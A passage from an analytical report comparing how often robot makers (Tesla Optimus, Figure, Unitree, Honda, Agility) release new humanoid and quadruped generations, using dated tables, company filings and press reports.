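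Tesla expects to deliver Optimus to outside companies around the end of 2027. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk estimated that a useful robot would be made at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). 中财网's *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (2026) wrongly gives the fourth quarter of 2026 for large-scale production and the second quarter of 2026, which had already ended, for production of the AI5 chip. Its own headline has "next year", and EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) gives 2027 for both, which agrees with what Tesla said in October.

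### Which date should count for version 3?

Dating a generation from its first public showing works well when a maker shows a prototype before manufacturing it, as nearly all have done. Tesla reversed the order, so it could have thousands of version 3 robots working in its own buildings while the gap since Gen 2, measured by first showings, continues to grow.

Two possible showings have already occurred, but neither is enough to end the gap. *Tesla случайно показала робота Optimus Gen 3 до официального анонса* (Jin, 2026) reports that people found images of version 3 hidden in Tesla's Android app in September 2026. Ubergizmo's *Leaked Tesla Optimus Humanoid Robot Gen 3 Cleaner Look* (2026) describes a gold-and-black robot. Still images don't prove that a machine works. Other reports described a version 3 robot serving at Tesla's diner in Los Angeles in March. If they were right, the gap ended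 after about 27 months. But nobody has confirmed them, and visitors may have seen an earlier version. Musk's comments at the end of March and in April also make sense only if Tesla had not yet shown the robot.

The length of the gap depends on which event replaces the missing one:

| Event for version 3 | Date | Months since Gen 2 was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Robot walking in private, according to Musk | By 31 March 2026 | 27 at most |
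| Start of production | By 21 October 2026 | 34 at most |
| First public showing | After 5 December 2026 | 36 at least |
| First delivery to another company | Around the end of 2027 (forecast) | About 48 |

Each alternative measures from Gen 2's first showing to a different kind of event, so none is a like-for-like comparison. Tesla never put Gen 2 into volume production or sold it, so the two versions can't be compared by when production or deliveries began. The time between their first steps could be longer or shorter than 27 months, because Gen 2 presumably walked in private before its video and version 3 may have walked well before Musk mentioned it.

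The gap of 36 months and counting is the right figure for comparing Tesla with other makers, since their gaps also run from one public showing to the next. It is a misleading estimate of how long the redesign took, because Version 3 had been walking for at least eight of those months, by Musk's account. Tesla spent that time on some mixture of finishing the design, building a factory and keeping the robot out of sight, and outsiders can't tell how much went to each.

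Even 27 months is nearly twice the first gap, and a lack of money or interest doesn't easily explain the increase. The hydraulic Atlas lasted eight years partly because its owners had no urgent need for a new one. Tesla, by contrast, stopped making two car models to make room for Optimus, and Musk expects the robot to bring in about 80% of the company's revenue in the long run. Tesla spent 2.76 billion dollars on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, up 69% in a year, though that also covers cars and AI.

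A better explanation is that version 3 had to meet a much harder standard. Gen 2 needed to work in a video, while version 3 has to survive months of use and suit a production line that can make a million robots a year. At the December meeting, Musk said volume manufacturing is 10 to 100 times as hard as designing a prototype, though he has an interest in making the delay sound unavoidable. Even so, Tesla replaced a car assembly line with a robot line in under six months, but it was still redesigning the new hand two years after showing it.

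## How quickly has Figure replaced its robots?

Figure showed its first three humanoids over about two years, with gaps of roughly 10 and 14 months. It announced a finished design for a fourth in May 2026 but had not shown the whole robot by early December. By then, about as much time had passed since the third robot as between the second and third.

| Robot | First shown | Months since the last one | Main change |
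|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 01 | October 2023 | – | First robot |
| Figure 02 | 6 August 2024 | 10 | New structure, hands, cameras and computing |
| Figure 03 | October 2025 | 14 | Nearly every component |
| Figure 04 | Only its hands so far | 14 so far | New hands, and probably most of the body |

Figure 01's launch date is the least certain. It comes from Martin, who put Figure 02's launch 10 months after Figure 01's, which points to October 2023, when Figure 01 first walked in public. Gasgoo's *Figure Founder* (2026) dates Figure 01's unveiling to March 2023, which would make the first gap 17 months.

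The other two dates are firmer. Popular Science's *Figure says its new humanoid robot can chat and learn* gives 6 August for Figure 02. Harvey (2025), in *Is Figure 03 the 'Model T' moment for robots?*, described Figure 03 on 13 October as newly released, so Gasgoo's launch date of May 2025 must be a mistake.

### What each redesign changed

Figure 02 had an exoskeleton-based body, in which the outer shell carries much of the load. Its hands had 16 degrees of freedom, and it could lift up to 44 pounds (20 kg), according to Inquirer's *Figure 02 robot can learn from its mistakes and correct itself*. It had six cameras on its head and both sides of its torso, and a second computing module that tripled how fast it could run AI models. A new load-bearing structure affects every limb, so Figure 02 counts as a new generation even if some of its joints came from Figure 01.

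The next redesign was more extensive. Figure lists actuators that can move twice as fast and produce more torque for their weight, a body with 9% less mass, and cameras with twice the frame rate and a quarter of the delay. Each hand gained a camera in the palm and fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. Figure designed those sensors itself after finding that none on the market would survive real use. Foam and washable fabric replaced hard outer surfaces, and coils in the feet let the robot charge by standing on a pad.

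Figure also switched from machined to tooled parts and spent a year building a supply chain for them. The second gap was four months longer than the first, but it involved more work because Figure 02 was a prototype and Figure 03 had to suit a factory line meant to build up to 12,000 robots a year.

### A new platform every 12 to 18 months

In early 2025 Brett Adcock, Figure's founder and chief executive, said that the company designs a new hardware platform every 12 to 18 months. The source is a summary of a talk on the Awesome Capital blog, so his exact words may have differed. By then Figure had replaced its robot only once, after 10 months, which is shorter than that range. The second gap between generations falls within the range, and the two gaps average 12 months.

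Release dates test Adcock's statement only indirectly, though, because he was talking about design. Figure has announced two finished designs. It said in *BotQ*, the announcement of its factory, that it had completed the design of Figure 03. The accompanying post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Figure Introduces BotQ Facility for Mass-Production of Humanoid Robots*, is dated 15 March 2025. On 13 May 2026 Adcock announced that the design of Figure 04 was final and that its first parts were on their way.

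Those announcements are 14 months apart, which again fits the claim. The interval between the two designs could be longer, because Figure may have finished the first one some time before announcing it. Figure may also have used a looser standard in 2025 than the formal review that Figure 04 passed.

Adcock's range therefore seems to describe fairly how often Figure finishes a design. It doesn't measure how long each robot takes to develop, but the factory announcement allows a rough estimate for Figure 03. By March 2025, Figure's engineers had been working on the manufacturing process for eight months, so they started around July 2024, just before the public saw Figure 02. If they began designing Figure 03 at the same time, the design took about eight months and the robot appeared seven months later, so development took about 15 months in total.

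Some of the design work could have started earlier, but any that relied on assembly times for Figure 02 had to wait until one had been built. Figure says its team timed every step of building Figure 02 and found that the number of parts and the way they were made accounted for most of the assembly time.

It is unclear whether Figure had already built a Figure 03 about seven months before showing it publicly. heise online's *Figure AI builds BotQ factory for mass production of humanoid robots* reported that Figure had manufactured one by the time it announced the factory, but Figure's own announcement mentions only a completed design. If heise was right, the gap between releases reflects preparations for production as well as the redesign.

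### Did the lessons from BMW arrive in time?

Figure says that faults in Figure 02 during its deployment at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, helped it improve Figure 03. Figure 02 picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a welding fixture, to within 5 mm of their target positions. Its forearm, which had to fit three degrees of freedom into a tight space without overheating, failed most often. Figure removed the forearm's circuit board and moving cables when it designed Figure 03.

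Most of the robots' operating time at BMW came after Figure had announced that the design of Figure 03 was complete. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the robot only practised outside production hours until some time in March 2025, when a single robot began doing a single task in live production. In February, Adcock had described a "fleet" of robots already performing "end-to-end operations" at the plant, but BMW's account is the safer guide to the timing.

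Figure reports more than 1,250 hours of running, in ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. That equals 125 shifts, or 25 weeks, which is nearly all of the six months of daily operation that Figure describes. The total therefore probably includes little of the earlier practice.

If live production started on Monday 3 March, the earliest working day that fits BMW's account, the robot could have worked ten shifts, or 100 hours, before the announcement on 15 March. That is 8% of its total hours, equivalent to about 7,000 of the 90,000 parts it eventually loaded. More than nine-tenths of the production experience therefore came too late to influence the design as it stood at the announcement.

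Figure did have some earlier experience to draw on. The Robot Report reports that BMW had tested Figure 02 for two weeks by August 2024, and Figure 01 before that. The robots for the main deployment also reached the plant before live production began. Figure says it delivered them within six months of bring-up and started full deployment within ten. Live production began no earlier than March 2025, so bring-up can't have been before about May 2024, and the two-week test means it can't have been much later than July. Figure must therefore have delivered the robots by about January 2025, which left at least several weeks for practice before the March announcement.

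Figure hasn't said when it first noticed the forearm problem, and the length of the learning loop depends on that date:

| When Figure noticed the fault | State of the Figure 03 design | Time until Figure 03 appeared |
|---|---|---|
| By the two-week test, mid-2024 | At an early stage, or not begun | 14 to 17 months |
| Between that test and mid-March 2025 | In progress | 7 to 14 months |
| After mid-March 2025 | Announced as complete | Less than 7 months |

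The first two are easier to believe than the third. Engineers could have noticed a weak forearm within weeks, and the later production hours would then have confirmed a problem they were already fixing. Figure could also have changed the design late, since rerouting a cable is usually easier than moving a joint. But removing a circuit board from a tightly packed forearm could have meant changing the surrounding parts after Figure had begun preparing the tools to make them.

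The engineers may also have changed the wrist to make the robot cheaper to build. They were trying to remove parts and assembly steps from the whole robot, and taking out a circuit board and its cables would have helped even if those parts had never failed. Figure published its account when it was retiring Figure 02, and had an obvious interest in crediting the deployment with as much as possible. The work at BMW may well have influenced the new wrist, but the wrist is poor evidence that Figure can go from finding a fault in a factory to producing a new robot within seven months.

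A fault in the body's layout that first appeared later in the deployment probably couldn't have been fixed until Figure 04. If it appeared in June 2025, for instance, it would still have been unfixed 18 months later, in December 2026.

Figure can correct smaller faults sooner. In its spring 2026 account of Figure 03 production, Figure says its engineers revise the hardware in response to failure reports, and that it runs upgrade and recall campaigns for robots already in use. New robots also squat, jog and do shoulder presses for thousands of cycles before they leave the factory, to bring out early failures. The factory's reliability team tests actuators and uses high-temperature ovens to find out how long parts last. With enough of this testing, Figure could find a fault like the one in the forearm without waiting for it to appear at a customer's plant.

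### Waiting for Figure 04

In February 2026, three months before he announced Figure 04's final design, Adcock called the robot the "iPhone one moment" for humanoid robots, according to TBPN Digest's *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026). In May, he described it as the company's biggest leap between generations. Figure 03 replaced nearly everything, so that is a large claim, and nobody outside the company can check it yet.

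Figure showed the new robot's hands on 3 October. Koetsier reported in November that the new hand can track its fingertips to the millimetre and has more actuators than an entire robot, without saying which robot. Koetsier also reported that Figure 04 was "fully designed". It isn't clear how this differed from the final design of May. Adcock may have been repeating old news at a company meeting, or the engineers may have changed something after May.

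The hands alone don't end the gap between generations, because the rest of the robot has yet to appear. On 6 December, nearly seven months after design lock, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) still listed Figure 03 as the company's current robot and noted that Adcock had given no date for revealing the next one.

Figure 03 also took about seven months to go from an announced design to a public showing, so the wait for Figure 04 isn't a sign of trouble so far. The gap between generations would reach 18 months, the top of Adcock's range, only if Figure 04 weren't shown until April 2027.

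Figure 04's designers had more robots to learn from than their predecessors did, but the timing problem from BMW has returned on a larger scale. Figure had delivered just over 350 Figure 03 robots by about the end of April 2026, two weeks before it locked the design of Figure 04, and it built the 1,000th by early November. Even if the factory met its target of 55 robots a week in those two weeks, more than half of the first thousand were built after design lock. Fixes for problems that appear only in those robots will have to wait for a revision of Figure 04 or for the generation after it.

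Some of Figure's hardware work never reaches a released robot. The company built a tendon-driven hand, in which cables pull the fingers, and then dropped it. A hand can be the hardest part of a humanoid to develop, as Tesla has found, and the time between robot generations is a poor measure of how long that work takes.

### Money, customers and staff

Money is unlikely to be limiting Figure's pace. The company raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 and had over $2 billion in cash in November 2026.

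Outside owners don't slow Figure down much either. Adcock said in November that the company had "well over a thousand" robots on its campus, about as many as it had built, so it still controls nearly all of them. Figure can therefore withdraw an old model when maintaining it becomes a nuisance, as it did with Figure 02, whereas Boston Dynamics has to consider the equipment its customers have attached to Spot.

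The way Figure disposed of those robots suggests, though not very reliably, that its technical staff's time limits the schedule. *F.02 Decommission* (2026), published on 30 September, explains that the company wanted to protect the custom actuators and other proprietary hardware inside them. Taking each robot apart would have used so much staff time that it would have delayed the launch of Figure 04, so Figure melted most of the fleet down instead.

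If that explanation is accurate, Figure is short of skilled staff time, as Boston Dynamics may have been when Spot's designers moved on to Atlas. But the announcement was also publicity for a film, made with Arnold Schwarzenegger's help, in which the robots jump into molten steel. The stunt also took a lot of work, including training a new AI model for the jump, having robots practise by leaping from the second floor of a building onto airbags, and shipping them to a foundry in Finland. Different employees may have done most of this, so the explanation could still be true, but it is weak evidence of how tight the schedule was.

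In the February interview, Adcock also gave a reason not to rush the next robot, arguing that Figure's robots needed more training data, not better hardware, to be able to work anywhere. The company planned to spend at least $100 million on data in 2026, and it can collect that data with the robots it already has. A new body would help most where the current one can't perform the movements the AI needs to learn, which may be why so much of the work on Figure 04 has gone into its hands.

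## How often does Unitree replace a robot, and how often does it add one?

Unitree launched at least eight legged robots from 2023 to 2025, about one every four and a half months. Half of them added to its range rather than replacing older robots. Unitree seems to take about two years to replace a robot with another of the same size and role. However, only one such gap can be dated to the month, and two of its current quadrupeds have already gone longer without a replacement.

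### The family tree

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016, after building a four-legged prototype called XDog as a master's student. The company redesigned XDog from scratch as Laikago, its first commercial robot. In its draft prospectus for a Shanghai share listing (May 2026), Unitree dates its later models by month for humanoids but only by year for most quadrupeds.

| Robot | Launched | Weight | Place in the range |
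|---|---|---|---|
| Laikago | 2017 | – | First quadruped |
| AlienGo | 2019 | 21.5 kg | Successor to Laikago |
| A1 | 2020 | 12 kg | Added small quadruped |
| Go1 | 2021 | 12 kg | Successor to A1 |
| B1 | 2022 | 50 kg | Added large quadruped |
| Go2 | 2023 | 15 kg | Successor to Go1 |
| B2 | 2023 | 60 kg | Successor to B1 |
| H1 | August 2023 | 47 kg | First humanoid, full-size |
| G1 | May 2024 | 35 kg | Added medium-size humanoid |
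| B2-W | 2024 | 85 kg | Wheeled version of B2 |
| R1 | July 2025 | 25 kg | Added small humanoid |
| A2 | 2025 | 37 kg | Probably successor to AlienGo |
| H2 | October 2025 | 70 kg | Successor to H1 |

The last column is partly a judgement based on size and use, because the robots' names are a poor guide. A2 weighs three times as much as A1 and is meant for industrial sites, so it does not seem to be A1's replacement, despite its name. Unitree was working on a "second-generation medium-size quadruped" when A2 came out, and AlienGo is the only earlier robot of roughly that size.

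By May 2026 the range also included four robots whose launch dates are not in the prospectus. Go2-W is a Go2 with wheels, and G1-D is a two-armed robot on a wheeled base. As2 is an 18-kg quadruped for inspection, research and teaching. GD01 weighs 420 kg, can walk on two legs or four, and is partly intended as a vehicle.

### Two ways to count

If every launch counts, Unitree has sped up a great deal. It released five robots in the six years from 2017 to 2022, or one every 14 months, and then eight in the next three years. Its four humanoids came out 9, 14 and 3 months apart.

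The gaps between a robot and its successor are harder to measure because release dates may give only the year. A1 came out in 2020 and Go1 in 2021, for example, so the gap between them could be anything from a few weeks to nearly two years.

| Role | From | To | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research quadruped | Laikago | AlienGo | 12 to 36 |
| Small quadruped | A1 | Go1 | Under 24 |
| Small quadruped | Go1 | Go2 | 12 to 36 |
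| Large quadruped | B1 | B2 | Under 24 |
| Full-size humanoid | H1 | H2 | 26 |
| Medium quadruped | AlienGo | A2 (probably) | 60 to 84 |
| Small quadruped | Go2 | No clear successor | 28 to 41 by May 2026 |
| Large quadruped | B2 | No successor | 28 to 41 by May 2026 |
| Medium humanoid | G1 | No successor | 24 by May 2026 |

The first five gaps average between 12 and 27 months, or between 22 and 34 months with AlienGo and A2 included. Two years is therefore a fair estimate for a typical replacement, but the dates also allow a noticeably shorter or longer estimate. These are launch dates, so the gaps between first showings would be different if Unitree showed any of these robots working before launch.

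The table shows that Unitree has become slower at replacing its large quadruped. B2 followed B1 in less than 24 months, but by May 2026 B2 had lasted at least 28. The small quadrupeds may show the same pattern. Go2 has lasted longer than A1 did, but As2 might count as Go2's successor because it is only 3 kg heavier and is also aimed at research and teaching. During this slowdown, Unitree was adding models faster than ever.

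Go1 may also have been a revision rather than a new generation. It has the same weight and standing height as A1, and its strongest joint produces 35 newton-metres of torque, against 33.5 for A1, though its body is 14.5 cm longer. Unitree's main aim seems to have been a lower price, since it sold Go1 for 16,000 yuan (about $2,200) as its first mass-market robot. If most of the parts came from A1, Go1 was a revision, and the gap between small-quadruped generations was the 24 to 48 months from A1 to Go2.

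G1 replaced H1 as Unitree's main seller, but H2 is H1's successor in size and shape. 郑 (2026), in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发*, calls H1 the main seller of the previous generation before G1. One could therefore count G1 as H1's replacement, which would make the gap only nine months. The company sold five humanoids in 2023, when H1 was the only model, and 412 in 2024, when the cheaper G1 arrived. But G1 is 132 cm tall and H1 about 180 cm, and Unitree kept using H1 where size and speed mattered. H1 won the 1,500-metre race at a robot games in August 2025, 15 months after G1 appeared.

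### What carries over from one model to the next

Unitree builds each joint as a module, with the motor, gearbox, control electronics, sensors and cooling in one housing. The gearbox is planetary, so several small gears circle a central one and share the load. Unitree shaped the gear teeth to survive the shocks of walking. A quick-release mount lets technicians swap a module. According to the prospectus, the company's models share technology for joint drives, structures, batteries, software and control algorithms.

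Unitree doesn't list which motor goes into which robot, so it is unclear how many parts its robots share. The wheeled models are the most obvious example of sharing. B2-W has the same body length as B2, and Go2-W the same as Go2, so each is probably the existing body with wheels in place of feet. Unitree also uses one of its own joint motors in a gripper it sells separately.

Reuse saves the most time when the new robot is smaller than the old one. In the simulations described earlier, the torque a biped needs rose with roughly the third or fourth power of its leg length. G1 is 73% as tall as H1. If its legs are shorter in the same proportion, it needs only about 30% to 40% of the torque, so Unitree can use motors it already makes for other robots. The engineers still have to design a frame, wiring and a battery pack, and retrain the walking software for the new body, but they already know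 the joints' strength and typical faults.

A successor usually has to do more than the robot it replaces, which makes the old motors less useful. H2 is almost the same height as H1 but weighs 23 kg more. It has six degrees of freedom in each leg instead of five, and seven in each arm instead of four. B2 can walk with more than 40 kg on its back, twice as much as B1. These changes probably required stronger joints and a new leg layout.

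Unitree develops some of those parts before it needs them for a particular robot, through separate projects for joint modules and for a common hardware platform of motors, frames, cooling and drive electronics. A gearbox with floating gears and shock-absorbing rings, designed to survive harder impacts, was in trial production in May 2026. A later robot can use the finished gearbox, and that robot's development time won't include the years spent on the gearbox.

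### In-house design, outside suppliers and hand assembly

Unitree makes its own core parts. Designing them in-house must help it develop robots quickly, because its engineers can change a motor to suit a robot without persuading a supplier. This is a common explanation for Unitree's speed, and Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* credits in-house parts with rapid iteration as well as lower costs. But Figure and Tesla design their own actuators too, so this can't explain much of the difference in speed between them and Unitree.

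Unitree assembles its robots and their core parts itself, but suppliers make most of the mechanical parts to its designs. Contractors mount components on circuit boards, mould plastic and do some of the machining. Mechanical parts made up half of Unitree's spending on materials in 2025. Unitree has to wait for these parts before it can build a new model, although it buys from many suppliers, and the top five received less than a quarter of its spending on materials.

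How Unitree assembles its robots may matter as much as who designs the parts. Workers do most of the assembly by hand, and Unitree can move them between products as demand changes. It built 26,032 quadrupeds and 5,716 humanoids in 2025, but its production machinery had a book value of only 11 million yuan (about $1.5 million) at the end of that year. Unitree says robot designs and manufacturing methods are still changing too fast to justify much equipment. Starting a new model therefore disrupts its factory far less than Optimus disrupted Tesla's, where workers had to remove a car line first.

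High sales of cheap robots help pay for Unitree's new models. Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* reports that the Go series spreads the cost of shared technology over many units, while the B series earns more per robot. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) puts sales from 2023 to 2025 at 33,294 quadrupeds and 5,632 humanoids.

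### What the project accounts reveal about development time

Unitree doesn't publish start or end dates for its development projects, but the prospectus lists each project's annual spending. The projects have descriptive titles instead of model names, so the robots in this table are inferred from size and purpose.

| Project | Probable robot | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
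| Small humanoid | G1 and R1 | 0.6 | 21.1 | 32.2 | 83.8 |
| First full-size humanoid | H1 | 3.8 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 26.3 |
| Second large humanoid | H2 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 | 33.0 |
| Small consumer quadruped | Go2 | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 35.0 |
| Large quadruped | B2 | 12.0 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 46.0 |
| Second medium quadruped | A2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 17.0 |

(All amounts are in millions of yuan. Ten million yuan is about $1.4 million.)

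These sums are small. Unitree spent more on the H1 project in 2025 than in the year it launched the robot, so the sums include years of later improvements as well as the initial design. But they leave out work on shared parts, so the cost of developing a robot up to its launch could be lower or higher than its project total.

By the end of 2023, five months before G1 launched, Unitree had spent only 0.6 million yuan on its small-humanoid project. Its research staff cost roughly 380,000 yuan each that year, so that would have paid for fewer than two of them for a year. If that project produced G1, Unitree either did most of the work specific to G1 in about five months, charged the early work to other projects, such as H1, or did both. In any of these cases, G1 seems to have drawn heavily on things Unitree already had.

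H2 is more surprising because it was a new generation. Its project had no spending before 2025, and Unitree launched the robot that October, so the dedicated work took less than ten months. Some earlier design work may have been part of the H1 project, which continued throughout. But if the accounts are roughly right, at least 16 of the 26 months between H1 and H2 passed before Unitree put serious effort into a successor. A2 looks similar, since 90% of its project's three-year spending came in the year it launched.

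That would make the two-year gap mostly a matter of priorities. Unitree had 104 research staff at the end of 2023 and 124 a year later, counting everyone, including software developers, who spent at least half their time on research. In 2024 it spent almost three times as much on the small humanoid as on the full-size one. Boston Dynamics may have made a similar choice when Spot's designers moved to other robots. Unitree's engineers, though, moved to a smaller humanoid that could use much of their previous work, and it sold in the thousands.

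### Is Unitree faster than American makers?

In the prospectus, Unitree claims to iterate much faster than the rest of the industry. Its main example is that G1 followed H1 after nine months, and R1 and H2 followed in 2025. Of G1, R1 and H2, only H2 replaced an earlier robot. Another example is a set of five upgrades to G1's acrobatics in early 2025, which may not have involved new hardware.

Figure has replaced its humanoids faster than Unitree, with gaps of 10 and 14 months between generations compared with Unitree's 26. Tesla's first gap and Boston Dynamics' latest one were also shorter than Unitree's, but both companies have at other times gone much longer without showing a new generation.

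Given its reputation, Unitree has a surprisingly small lead in the number of humanoid models. It launched four in 26 months, and Figure showed three in 24. Its lead is large only if you count quadrupeds, which Figure and Tesla don't make.

Unitree has clearly replaced its quadrupeds faster than its American rival Boston Dynamics, bringing out Go1, Go2, B1 and B2 while Boston Dynamics kept selling essentially one Spot. But B2 has gone more than two years without a successor, and Unitree may be starting to treat it as a stable product, as Boston Dynamics does with Spot.

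Accounting for money makes the comparison with Figure more favorable to Unitree. Unitree spent 145 million yuan (about $20 million) on all its research in 2025, while Figure raised more than $1 billion that year. Unitree also sold 5,215 humanoids in 2025, so it was supporting far more customers than Figure while designing new robots.

Changes within a model make it harder to count how often Unitree replaces or adds a robot. Unitree reports that H1 ran at 3.3 metres per second in 2024, more than 5 in 2025 and 10 in 2026. Better software could explain part of the increase, but tripling the robot's speed may also have required new motors or lighter legs. If so, Unitree substantially revised H1's hardware at least once without renaming it, and improves its robots more often than its launches suggest.

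Unitree now has much more money for new hardware. Its share sale in August 2026 was expected to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, according to China Daily. The company had planned to spend 1.56 billion yuan on robot bodies and new products, more than ten times all its research spending in 2025, and 624 million on a factory with automated assembly lines. The product budget could let Unitree work on several successors at once, but the automated lines could make each design change more expensive than it is with hand assembly.

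## Have other makers gone faster or slower?

Other makers have gone from six months to about seven years between versions. Honda and Agility Robotics took longer between versions as their robots became more capable. Some of the shortest gaps are between versions that may be only revisions. The shortest development time these makers report is five months, for a research prototype.

### Honda, 1986 to 2011

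The Japanese carmaker Honda worked on humanoids for 25 years with very little to sell. Its *History of Robotics Development* lists every robot but gives the month only for P2 and P3.

| Robot | Date | Time since the last one | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 1986 | – | A pair of walking legs |
| E1 to E3 | 1987–1991 | – | Faster, less cautious walking |
| E4 to E6 | 1991–1993 | – | Better balance |
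| P1 | 1993 or later | – | Torso and arms |
| P2 | December 1996 | – | Battery and computers on board |
| P3 | September 1997 | 9 months | 80 kg lighter |
| ASIMO | 2000 | About 3 years | Smaller, with smoother walking |
| Running ASIMO | 2004–2005 | 4 to 5 years | Running |
| Last ASIMO | 2011 | 6 to 7 years | Hopping, faster running, more skilful hands |

E0 took 15 seconds per step because it always kept its centre of gravity above the sole of a foot. To make robots walk faster, the engineers studied how people and animals walk, wrote walking programs based on human data and tried them on new robots. They built six more in about seven years, or one every 14 months on average. These robots had no arms or torso, so each took much less work to build than a modern humanoid.

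The dating rule used here would exclude E0 to E6 and P1, because Honda's record mentions no public showing of them. The series of public robots therefore starts with P2, shown in December 1996, ten years into the programme.

The nine months between P2 and P3 are the shortest dated gap, yet P3 was 22 cm shorter and weighed 130 kg instead of 210 kg. Honda had reconsidered the materials and spread the control electronics around the body. But Honda treats P1, P2 and P3 as a single phase of research that ran from 1993 to 1997, so work on P3 could easily have begun before P2 appeared. The September date for P3 is when Honda completed it, and the first public showing may have come later.

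According to Honda, ASIMO came out near the end of 2000, four years after P2. It is harder to tell which later versions were new hardware generations, because Honda describes what each could do, not which parts were new. The 2001 version had a better interface for a new rental business, and the 2002 version could recognise faces and gestures. The 2007 changes let several robots share work and charge themselves. All three were probably revisions rather than new generations.

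Running puts much higher loads on the legs than walking does. In 2004 Honda described a "next-generation ASIMO", which ran at 6 km/h by 2005. The 2011 version reached 9 km/h, hopped on one leg, opened a bottle and used sign language, so its hands at least must have changed. If the 2004 and 2011 robots were both new generations, Honda slowed from a new robot roughly every year to one every four to seven years.

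Honda probably redesigned ASIMO infrequently because each version had to demonstrate something new, and the new abilities depended on control and perception as well as on the body. A shortage of money is a less likely explanation, since a company of Honda's size could have afforded more frequent redesigns. Honda's *What We Learned From ASIMO* describes the results as abilities to move safely among people, use hands and interact with people. The hydraulic Atlas also lasted for years while its engineers taught it new skills. Researchers in both programmes could make progress without a new body, and they had no customers waiting for one.

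Honda's history lists no ASIMO after 2011, so the final gap never closed.

### From Cassie to Digit 5

Agility, an Oregon company called Agility Robotics until 2026, took three and a half years on its latest redesign even though it had paying customers. The first three dates below come from *Agility Robotics*, a profile by the investment research group Contrary Research, and the last comes from the company's own *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026).

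| Robot | First shown | Months since the robot above | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie | 2017 | – | Legs only |
| Digit v1 | 2019 | 12 to 36 | Torso, arms, sensors and more computing |
| Digit v4 | March 2023 | 39 to 50, with two versions in between | Head and new grippers |
| Digit 5 | 15 September 2026 | 42 | Legs, actuators, battery and safety system |

Cassie grew out of research at Oregon State University, where Jonathan Hurst's laboratory had built ATRIAS, a two-legged machine that walked and ran outdoors, before Hurst and two colleagues founded Agility in 2015. According to *Agility Digit*, an online profile, DARPA funded Cassie's development with $1 million over 16 months. This gives a rough idea of how long Cassie took, but a grant can start after design work begins or end before the robot is finished. The 16 months also exclude the earlier research on ATRIAS, which the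 laboratory had built to test theories of how legs walk and run.

The versions of Digit between 2019 and 2023 came 13 to 17 months apart on average, but it isn't clear how many of them were new generations. The Robot Report described new grippers and a head with animated eyes on v4, but the robot kept its backward-bending legs, so even v4 may have been a revision. If so, the gap before Digit 5 is longer than 42 months.

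Agility revised Digit v4 again in March 2025. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported stronger limbs and grippers that could grasp from more angles. The robot also gained a battery that lasted up to four hours, automatic docking and a new emergency stop. The stop kept the motors powered while Digit slowed down, because a standing robot falls over if its motors lose power.

Digit 5 is a new generation. It has human-like legs instead of backward-bending ones, and actuators that Agility designed itself, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). It can work as high as 2.2 m, up from 1.68 m. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it carries 50 pounds (23 kg), up from 35 pounds (16 kg).

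The new Digit weighs 284 pounds (129 kg), about twice the 140 pounds (64 kg) of v4, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Agility Launches Digit 5*. It gained 65 kg to lift 7 kg more, reach higher and work without a fence. Agility has not explained what added the weight. Some of it could come from the kind of chain reaction seen in the small quadruped Oncilla.

The battery now lasts 90 minutes and charges in nine minutes, so the robot can work for almost 22 hours a day if it goes straight back to work after every charge. Boston Dynamics also considered fast charging for Atlas but chose swappable batteries.

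Customers' needs seem to have been the main reason for the redesign. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, which made large fleets impractical. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, told Claims Journal that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own 10-by-20-foot enclosure. Agility was already describing safe work beside people as a goal in March 2025, so it took at least 18 months to turn that need into a robot it could show publicly, and customers will have to wait longer to receive one.

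Digit 5's expected release date has slipped repeatedly. Contrary Research reports that in March 2025 Agility was preparing to roll it out by the end of that year. In March 2026, Agility said it was on track to deliver a robot that could work safely beside people in 2026. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* gave December 2026 for the first units. At the September launch, Koetsier reported early access in mid-2027 and wider availability late that year. If "roll out" and "early access" mean roughly the same thing, the delay is about 18 months.

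The accounts Agility had to file before merging with a listed shell company in November 2026 offer some clues about why. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) covers the finances and sales plans in that filing but gives no development time for Digit. Agility spent $91.6 million on research and development in 2025, according to *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (智东西, 2026). Unitree spent about $20 million that year and launched three legged robots, while Agility showed no new generation.

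That comparison is unfair to Agility in some ways. American engineers cost more, and the sum must include software and safety work as well as the new body. But it still suggests that a large research budget isn't enough to produce frequent redesigns.

Agility's finances may still have limited its pace. It used about $100 million of cash in 2025, and managers warned in the filing that, without the merger, existing cash wouldn't cover the following year. A company that short of cash has to be careful about ordering tools and parts for a new robot. *First humanoid robot on the street* (Turoczy, 2026) reports that the merger and related funding brought in about $465 million before expenses. Digit 5 was already public by then, so the new money can speed up production more than it could have sped up the design.

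Customers can also be a reason to change a robot's body rather than keep it the same. Spot's buyers could use the robot as it was, but Digit's wanted something the existing body couldn't safely do. Crowe reports more than $300 million in orders for Digit 5, all from one customer. Agility's total revenue for 2025 was $1.8 million. The orders give Agility a strong reason to replace v4, even though v4 had worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites.

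### Three makers with shorter gaps

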